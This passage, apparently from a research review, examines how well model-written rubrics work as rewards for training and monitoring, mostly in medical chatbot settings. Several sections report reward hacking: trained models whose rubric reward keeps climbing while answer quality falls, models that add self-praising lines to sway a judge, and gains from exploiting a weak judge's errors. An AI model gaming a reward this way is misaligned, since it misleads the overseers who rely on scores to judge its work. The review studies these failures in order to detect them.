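|---|---|---|
| Pass the model-written rubric | Expert criteria it had failed | 11% gained with Opus 5's rubrics, no clear gain with the others |
| Fail the model-written rubric | Expert criteria it had passed | 55% to 70% lost |
| Pass the expert rubric | Model-written criteria it had failed | A clear gain only on Qwen's rubrics |
| Fail the expert rubric | Model-written criteria it had passed | 40% to 65% lost |

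When responses passed the model-written rubrics, Opus 5's rubrics gained 11 percentage points more than Qwen's (95% interval 4 to 17). Their 6-point lead over Deepseek's could be due to chance. Semantic matching and score correlation had shown only small differences among the three models.

The researchers also edited the original responses to change whether they met one model-written criterion at a time. When they edited a response to pass a criterion it had failed, the results under the expert rubric did not change for 82% to 87% of the criteria. When they edited a response to fail a criterion it had passed, the results did not change for 47% to 57%.

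A likely reason is that GPT-5.6-Terra already does the obvious things, which both rubrics list, so the criteria it fails are mostly ones that appear in only one rubric. The similarity ratings support this. On a scale from 0 to 9, the model-written criteria that responses passed averaged about 4.5 for similarity to the closest expert criterion, compared with about 3.5 for those that responses failed.

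Single edits can also expose redundancy. In the expert rubrics, 53% of the edits that made a response fail a criterion also made it fail another criterion in the same rubric. Some of these criteria may depend on each other without being redundant.

### Detecting decline and rewarding improvement

These results suggest that a rubric can be good enough for monitoring but not for training. A hospital that changes its chatbot's instructions and wants to know whether the answers have become worse needs a rubric whose score falls when quality falls. When responses failed the experts' criteria, they also failed about half of the model-written criteria they had been passing. Training needs quality to rise when the score rises. Even with Opus 5's rubrics, a response that passed every model-written criterion met only about one in nine of the expert criteria it had been failing.

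The main reason to be careful with this conclusion is that the two kinds of edit differ greatly in size. Editing a response to fail a whole model-written rubric cut it to 42% of its original length on average, while editing it to pass made it 46% longer. A response that has lost more than half of its text would probably fail many criteria in any rubric. A useful control would be to cut responses to the same length without looking at a rubric and count how many expert criteria they no longer meet, but Skalnes and colleagues don't report one.

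The single edits are less open to this objection, because those that made a response fail a criterion kept 92% of its length. About half of these edits moved an expert criterion, compared with fewer than one in five of the edits in the other direction, so the asymmetry remains. But they also changed about twice as many words (63 compared with 29), which gave them more chances to move an expert criterion by accident.

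GPT-5.6-Terra made the edits itself, and a model asked to change one thing often changes others. *RATE* (2024), a method for studying models that score responses, checks for this by having a model rewrite a response twice, once to change a chosen quality and once to change it back. If the score doesn't return to its original value, the rewriting has altered something else. Researchers should also confirm that each edit worked, because a low transfer means little if the edited response still fails the criterion it was edited to pass.

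A minimal edit also differs from training. The editor sees the criteria and can satisfy each with a phrase, but a model in training isn't shown them and has to learn habits that satisfy many rubrics at once. Those habits could improve responses more widely than a minimal edit does, or do damage that it avoids. Interventional transfer therefore measures how much improvement satisfying the criteria guarantees, which may be less than training would produce.

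The expert rubric is also the standard for this measure, so the figure of 82% to 87% doesn't mean those criteria are bad. Like semantic matching, the measure needs a baseline from two independent expert rubrics. If editing a response to pass one physician's rubric made it meet only 15% of the criteria it had failed on another's, Opus 5's 11% would be a good result.

Finally, these results come from medical conversations and mainly from one response model. The asymmetry also appeared with other response models, except Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Those two models' ordinary responses passed 56% and 58% of the expert criteria, near the middle of the range for the eight models tested, so unusually good or bad answers don't explain the exceptions. A project should run the test on responses from the model it plans to monitor or train.

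### Edits with a known effect

Researchers can run a simpler test without expert rubrics by making edits that clearly improve or worsen a response. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports such a test on an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, with rubrics from RubricHub's medical collection. The table shows the average change in reward on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Edit | Change in reward |
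|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |

The paraphrase is the control, and it shows that changes of about a point are too small to interpret. By that standard, the rubrics rewarded responses for mentioning things, but scores barely changed when the most important advice was removed. This is partly because rubrics of this kind average around 30 criteria, so with equal weights each criterion is worth only about 3 points, however serious the omission.

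Skalnes and colleagues' edits made responses worse in many ways at once, which limits the case for using model-written rubrics to detect decline. A single dangerous omission may barely change the total score, so anyone monitoring a medical chatbot should check the verdicts on the critical criteria separately.

The problem may lie in how the criteria are scored rather than in the criteria themselves. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if a response met every criterion in a group, naming an item changed the reward by −0.3 instead of +7.3. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points, so grouping removed the reward for padding but did not substantially penalize the omission.

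The test results also varied by subject. Naming an item raised the reward by 2.4 points in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, but not in science, where criteria often require a derivation. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 10.8 to 22.7 points in all four subjects.

Training a small Qwen model on the medical rubrics then had the effect the edits suggested. Its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a second set of criteria, which covers matters such as stating an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians wrote both sets, so even a large gain on one expert rubric would not guarantee a better answer.

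### Writing bad responses on purpose

Editing responses tests the criteria a rubric already has. Adversarial probing can help find missing ones. A model writes responses that score well but are poor or incomplete, and an author model adds criteria for the flaws. Tkachenko and colleagues' pipeline includes such a step.

Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, train a model to find the gaps. They start with eight questions that have expert-verified answers:

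1. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to each question. Qwen3-32B, the author model, compares them with the expert's answer and proposes criteria.
2. GPT-4o applies each criterion to all five answers. The criterion's value is the expert answer's score minus the average score of the other four.
3. The system stores the criteria by topic, along with their values. After one pass through the eight questions, the author model no longer sees the experts' answers and uses the best stored criteria as a guide.
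4. When the values stop improving, the researchers train an answering model to score well on the current rubrics. Its new answers replace the old ones, and the process repeats.

The new answers meet the old criteria, so the author model has to find other differences between them and the expert's answer. In one case, a 69-year-old man has had trouble speaking and weakness on his right side for five hours because of a blocked artery in the brain. The expert recommends removing the clot mechanically and explains that the clot-dissolving drug generally works best within about four and a half hours. The trained model's answer has more clinical detail but explains the choice less clearly. The system therefore added a criterion, with a value of 0.58, that requires a response to compare the recommended treatment with the alternatives.

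To test the rubrics, Xu and colleagues used them to train Qwen3-8B on medical questions and on summaries of US government reports. OpenAI's o4-mini compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, using the expert's answer as a guide. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Source of the rubrics | Medical questions | Government reports |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the dataset | 49.6% | none available |
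| Written from a few examples | 51.2% | 48.9% |
| SibylSense without adversarial answers | 56.0% | 52.6% |
| SibylSense with adversarial answers | 60.6% | 52.9% |

The adversarial answers added 4.6 points for medicine and 0.3 for reports. Telling a 4.6-point gain from chance takes roughly 900 comparisons for each model, before allowing for differences between training runs. The 0.3-point gain for reports is no evidence of an effect.

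The criteria stored before the adversarial step show a weakness in using expert answers this way. Some of the highest values, up to 1.0, went to criteria that forbid markdown formatting or require a single paragraph. The experts' answers probably happened to be plain paragraphs, so these criteria separated them from the model's answers without measuring medical quality. Because o4-mini also judged the final answers against the experts' answers, some of the improvement could come from imitating the experts' style.

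### Who decides that a response is bad

*RubricArmor* automates the whole process. An attacking model writes a response and names its flaw. The attack counts only if the response gets full marks and a quality judge confirms that the flaw is serious. A repair to the rubric counts only if the response then loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

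Rubrics from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite identified the better response 70.1% of the time before this process and 77.1% after it, averaged over nine sets of response pairs. Describing possible flaws without writing a response gave 71.7%, and writing passing responses without deliberate flaws gave 72.8%. The finished rubrics were hardly longer, so the gain didn't come from adding more criteria. The gain was much smaller for some stronger models that wrote rubrics. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose by 11.5 points with Gemini's rubrics and by 0.9 with GLM-5.1's.

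These figures come from existing response pairs, so they don't directly show how well the rubrics would handle new responses written to exploit them. Fu and colleagues test this more directly by having GPT-4o write a response that satisfies the rubric but is otherwise as poor as possible, then rate its quality from 0 to 10. A higher rating means the rubric left less room for a bad response.

Both methods rely on a model to judge what is bad. In RubricArmor, the same model attacks the rubric, confirms the flaw, repairs the rubric and reviews the repair, so it can miss the same medical error at every step. It can also change a sound criterion because the scoring judge misapplied it. A person can tell a flawed criterion from a misapplied one by checking whether the attacking response meets the criteria it was scored as meeting.

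*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) shows how much the confirmation step matters. The benchmark has 169 tasks that nobody can complete as asked, each with a record of what an honest answer may and may not claim. On 45 of the tasks, even the best author model's rubrics rewarded a dishonest answer 36% of the time, while rubrics that followed the record never did. But for one author model, the measured rate was 33%, 76% or 67% depending on how the researchers verified the attacks, even though the rubrics, attacks and scores stayed the same. A claim that a rubric resists attack therefore means little without a description of how the attacks were verified.

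Each repair also tends to block only one mistake. In an example from the RubricArmor paper, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the name. Adding a criterion about the continent catches this error but not a false statement about the population. A general ban on false statements would cover both, but it would be ungrounded unless the judge could check them. Probing with bad responses also can't reveal needless strictness, because it doesn't test whether good responses fail.

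Some systems keep changing the criteria during training. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the model that writes the criteria and the model being trained improve against each other within every training step. This may close gaps in the criteria as they appear, but it means people can't approve a final version before training starts.

### The human work

Interventional transfer requires an expert rubric for every prompt in the sample. At the clinicians' rate of 17.7 minutes per rubric, 105 rubrics would take about 31 hours, or 62 hours with a second expert to provide the missing baseline. Models do the editing and scoring, so a project can evaluate another author model on the same sample with little extra human work. Edits with a known effect don't require expert rubrics, but someone who knows the subject still has to confirm that the deleted sentence was important and that the added test was unnecessary.

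SibylSense needs only eight verified answers for each type of task, and RubricArmor needs no human labels. But an expert should read a sample of the responses that supposedly exposed a flaw, along with the criteria the system added because of them. In the stroke case, the expert would have to decide whether the longer answer was worse. It discussed patients who can have the clot removed up to 24 hours after a stroke, which some doctors might consider more useful than a comparison with the drug.

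## Small training runs as a check on criteria

Reading, matching and editing criteria only predict what a rubric would do in training. A small training run tests that prediction directly:

1. Choose a small model and a set of prompts, and hold some of the prompts back.
2. Train one copy of the model on each candidate set of rubrics, keeping everything else the same.
3. Save each model at regular intervals.
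4. Have the saved models and the untrained one answer the held-out prompts, and grade the answers by a standard that the candidate rubrics did not supply. This could be expert-written rubrics, human preferences or judges from another developer.

Unlike Skalnes and colleagues' edits, a training run also shows what habits the model picks up.

### A rising reward proves nothing

The outside standard is essential because the training reward usually rises whether or not the answers improve. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Late in training, all three earned about 97% or 98% of the available reward, but in order of size they averaged only 16%, 23% and 28% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them on HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 prompts with physician-written rubrics.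 The reward hardly reflected the differences between the models on the outside test.

An outside standard can also be misleading. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on human-written rubrics. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a model judges answers against a reference model's, rose from 30.0% to 46.4%. After a correction for length, the win rate barely changed, from 28.2% to 28.0%, so by that measure the gain came from longer answers.

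### Rubricon's run

Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B once on Rubricon's rubrics and once on those from RRD, the strongest rival method. They used 1,204 HealthBench prompts for training and held out 500. Each trained model answered every held-out prompt three times, and three judges scored the answers with the physicians' rubrics.

| Judge | Trained on RRD's rubrics | Trained on Rubricon's rubrics | Difference |
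|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7077 | 0.7392 | 0.0315 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.6482 | 0.6753 | 0.0271 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5357 | 0.5710 | 0.0353 |

The 95% interval for Gemini's difference runs from 0.0207 to 0.0427. Gemini also gave the rewards in training, so the models could have learned what Gemini in particular scores highly, but the difference was nearly the same with the other judges. The absolute scores varied much more between judges, so scores from different judges shouldn't be compared.

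The Rubricon-trained model scored 20.5% above the starting model, so the starting model scored about 0.613. Training with RRD's rubrics raised that score by about 0.094, and training with Rubricon's raised it by about 0.126, a third more. A third model trained on the physicians' own rubrics would have shown how much more improvement was possible.

The interval reflects variation among prompts, not among training runs, so repeating the training could give a different gap. Both methods also had physician-written example answers when they produced the rubrics, so the result doesn't show how well either works without expert material. The physicians' rubrics may also favour long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics rewards answers for including something. Asking judges to compare the two models' answers without a rubric would help test whether a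 preference for length affected the result.

### Human-written rubrics as a reward

Gunjal and colleagues compared human-written and model-written rubrics as rewards. They trained a small Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others using physician-written rubrics.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
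| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the model that writes the rubrics a reference answer added 3.9 points. The model-written rubrics' 1.1-point lead over human-written ones could be chance, since the interval for Rubricon's run is ±1.1 points. A tie would still be a good result for the model-written rubrics, because physicians also wrote the rubrics used in the test.

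However, GPT-4o-mini gave both the training rewards and the final scores. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with three leading models, it wrongly passed about 10% of medical criteria, so part of any gain may come from exploiting its mistakes.

The choice of model to write the rubrics made little difference. Without reference answers, rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, compared with 32.4% for o3-mini's and 34.2% for GPT-4o's. The rubrics may have been about equally useful, or the run may have been too small to show a difference.

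Rezaei and colleagues found that models did better when trained with human-written rubrics than with rubrics written by o3-mini. They scored 61.0% against 58.8% on held-out general prompts, and 39.2% against 37.1% on expert science questions. Here too, the tests were graded with human-written rubrics, which may favour a model trained on similar ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that needs no rubric, training with o3-mini's rubrics gave a score 0.4 points higher, which is too small a difference to matter.

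### Experts compare research plans

The strongest evidence from people comes from Goel and colleagues, who trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the model graded the plans. Before seeing the criteria, the 25 experts who later approved 84% of them compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals.

The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of annotations, plus or minus 5.3 points. The paper's abstract gives this as 70% of goals, but each goal had three annotations. The experts were unanimous on 33 goals, favouring the trained model on 31 and the untrained one on 2. If each expert had independently chosen the trained model's plan 70% of the time, they would be expected to agree on the trained model for about 34 goals and the untrained one for about 3. So the experts thought the trained model was better overall,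 but they hardly agreed about which goals it did better on.

Separate results for each criterion showed problems that a single preference figure would have hidden. The trained model's plans won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the goal's requirements but only 43.7% on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility. Claude-4-Sonnet graded the plans as less cost-efficient as training went on, while the model's own grades for cost-efficiency rose.

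A successful training run doesn't show that the criteria suited the particular goals they were written for. When Goel and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of criteria it met rose from 12.0% to 29.7%. With only seven general guidelines as the reward, such as being specific and justifying each step, it rose to 20.9%, about half of the gain. A model trained on medical goals also did better on goals from recent preprints than a model trained on preprints. Researchers could test whether the specific criteria matter by shuffling the rubrics among the prompts and training again. If the shuffled rubrics worked nearly as well, the specific criteria would have contributed little to the gain.

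### Failing among the best responses

Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100 because, after about step 120, its own grades kept rising while Claude-4-Sonnet's began to diverge. In Yang and colleagues' medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the HealthBench-Hard score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. This is over-optimisation, in which the model keeps gaining reward after its answers have stopped improving. A medical run that ended at step 200 would not have shown the decline.

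A rubric can cause this even if it ranks ordinary responses well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why with a simplified model. Rank the untrained model's responses from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), once by true quality and once by the rubric. Training multiplies the probability of a response with rubric rank $u$ by an amount proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. The average true rank of the trained model's responses is then

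$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true rank of the response that the rubric places at $u$. As $\beta$ shrinks, the exponential puts nearly all the weight on the responses that the rubric likes best.

Suppose a rubric puts 99% of responses in the right order but places the worst 1% above all the others, perhaps because they mention every relevant term without explaining any. Its rank correlation with true quality is still 0.94. The formula gives these averages:

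| $\beta$ | Average rubric rank | Average true rank |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

Quality rises with the rubric's score at first, then collapses. A test on eight random responses would have a 92% chance of including none of the bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that real rubrics are much less accurate when comparing better responses. The first rubrics GPT-4.1 drafted agreed with its own direct preferences on 66.2% of response pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Agreement can fall below 50% because ties count as errors.

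To improve the rubrics, GPT-4.1 compared the two highest-scoring responses, wrote criteria that captured the difference, and repeated the process with the new top two. In one medical case, two strong answers had tied until a new criterion required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Four rounds with responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised agreement on the stronger pairs to 49.2%.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the medical rubrics. Its win rate against a stronger version of itself was 21.7% with the first drafts and 31.4% with the refined rubrics. Using responses from several leading models raised the win rate to 34.4%, although agreement on the stronger pairs was slightly lower, at 47.9%. Choosing rubrics by agreement would therefore have missed the ones that produced the highest win rate. In longer runs, models trained on the first drafts peaked early and then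 declined. The refined rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so some of the gain could reflect its own biases. But scores on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also rose, from 0.300 with the first drafts to 0.351 with the most varied set of responses.

### Why a check can expire

Training can also produce behaviour that no earlier response contained. Rezaei and colleagues cite models that learn to praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which can persuade a judge that the advice is relevant. Tests on responses written before training could not have caught this if none of those responses contained such praise.

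Their remedy, online rubric elicitation, adds criteria while the model trains:

1. For each prompt, the current model and an earlier version write eight responses each.
2. o3-mini compares the responses in pairs and turns important differences into new weighted criteria.
3. It removes duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the current responses with the original and new criteria together, and the model updates.

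For example, a rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide gives full marks for saying that limewater turns milky. A response that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same marks as a more focused one. Comparing the two can produce a criterion that separates them.

| Training | General prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Expert science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
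| None | 55.4% | 30.0% | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| Model-written rubrics | 58.8% | 39.5% | 28.2% | 37.1% |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0% | 46.4% | 28.0% | 39.2% |
| Human-written, with criteria added during training | 63.2% | 55.0% | 30.4% | 41.5% |

The added criteria helped on every measure, including the one that corrects for length, but the gain may not come from updating the criteria as the model changes. Criteria drawn from single responses by the initial model raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 48.1%, so some of the benefit comes from having more criteria. The rest could come from comparing pairs of responses. Running all the pairwise comparisons before training and then freezing the rubrics would separate the effect of comparing pairs from the effect of updating the criteria. The experiment also started from human-written rubrics, so it doesn't show whether the method can fix poor model-written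 ones.

*MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises criteria and the weights of criteria groups in response to the trained model's errors, while trying to preserve the original requirements. *RubricArmor* makes its repairs before training, which the paper presents as a complement to fixes made during training.

Online elicitation would produce around 36,000 criteria over three passes through 1,500 general prompts, at about eight new criteria per prompt on each pass. That is more than twice the 15,528 that people wrote for those prompts, and people could read only a sample. Fixed criteria still need new tests on responses from later in training. For instance, Bansal and colleagues' admission test could use 100 new examples from the latest saved model.

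### Finding the cause of a bad result

Rubricon's run used about 28,000 criteria and produced one average score per judge. If a score had fallen, it would not have shown which criteria were responsible. Researchers can test one kind of criterion, such as those about formatting, by removing it and training again, but each kind they suspect requires another run.

The judge may also cause a poor result. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model on the same medical rubrics with each of two judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the trained model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the score reached 0.316 and was still rising when training ended. A team that used only GPT-4o-mini might have wrongly blamed the rubrics for the whole decline.

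To separate the effect of the judge from that of the rubrics, three leading models regraded the saved answers with the same rubrics. Late in training, they unanimously rejected 65% (by weight) of the credit that GPT-4o-mini had newly awarded, up from 39% at the start. For GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Leading models then compared the trained and untrained models' answers without rubrics. Overall quality had fallen by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale after training with GPT-4o-mini, and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. The better judge removed more than half of the decline, and the rubrics probably explain much of what remained.

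The training method also affects the results. Yang and colleagues scored each group of responses on a random half of the criteria, redrawn at every step. With the same rubrics and judge, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. A rubric that fails under one training method may therefore be usable under another.

Results from a small model may not carry over to a larger one. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the credit that GPT-4o-mini wrongly awarded grew by about 25 points whether the trained model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. In Yang and colleagues' medical runs, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude rejected fell with model size, from 58% at 1.7 billion parameters to 40% at 8 billion. Small runs may therefore exaggerate some problems. But even 32 billion parameters is small, and a more capable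 model might write false medical claims that fool a judge able to catch a small model's attempts.

Training a small model also leaves the hardest criteria untested, because a criterion that every response fails has no effect under GRPO. If such a criterion rewards the wrong thing, the fault will appear only when a larger model starts to satisfy it.

### Compute and human work

Rubricon's run generated about 77,000 responses for each set of rubrics, from 1,204 prompts, with eight passes and eight responses per prompt in each pass. With 23.4 criteria per rubric, that required about 1.8 million verdicts. Grading the final model took about 22,000 verdicts per judge. If the final judge cost twenty times as much per verdict, roughly the price difference between Yang and colleagues' two judges, it would add only about a quarter to the cost of judging. There is therefore little reason to save money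 by using the training judge for the final evaluation.

Small training runs need only modest hardware by industry standards. Gunjal and colleagues used one machine with eight H100 chips, and Goel and colleagues used two machines with A100 chips for their 30-billion-parameter model and its judge.

Human work goes mainly into the outside standard. At the clinicians' rate of 17.7 minutes per rubric, writing expert rubrics for 500 held-out prompts would take about 148 hours. The number needed depends on the difference that the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% level, they need about

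$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

prompts, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt. The standard error in Rubricon's run implies that $s$ is about 0.127. Detecting a difference of 0.0315 would then take about 130 prompts and 38 hours of writing, while a difference of 0.01 would take nearly 1,300 prompts and 375 hours. These numbers don't allow for variation between training runs, which only repeated training can measure.

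Direct comparison by experts costs more over time than expert rubrics, because every new model needs new comparisons. Researchers can reuse a set of expert rubrics for many runs, as long as they set aside some prompts for a final test.
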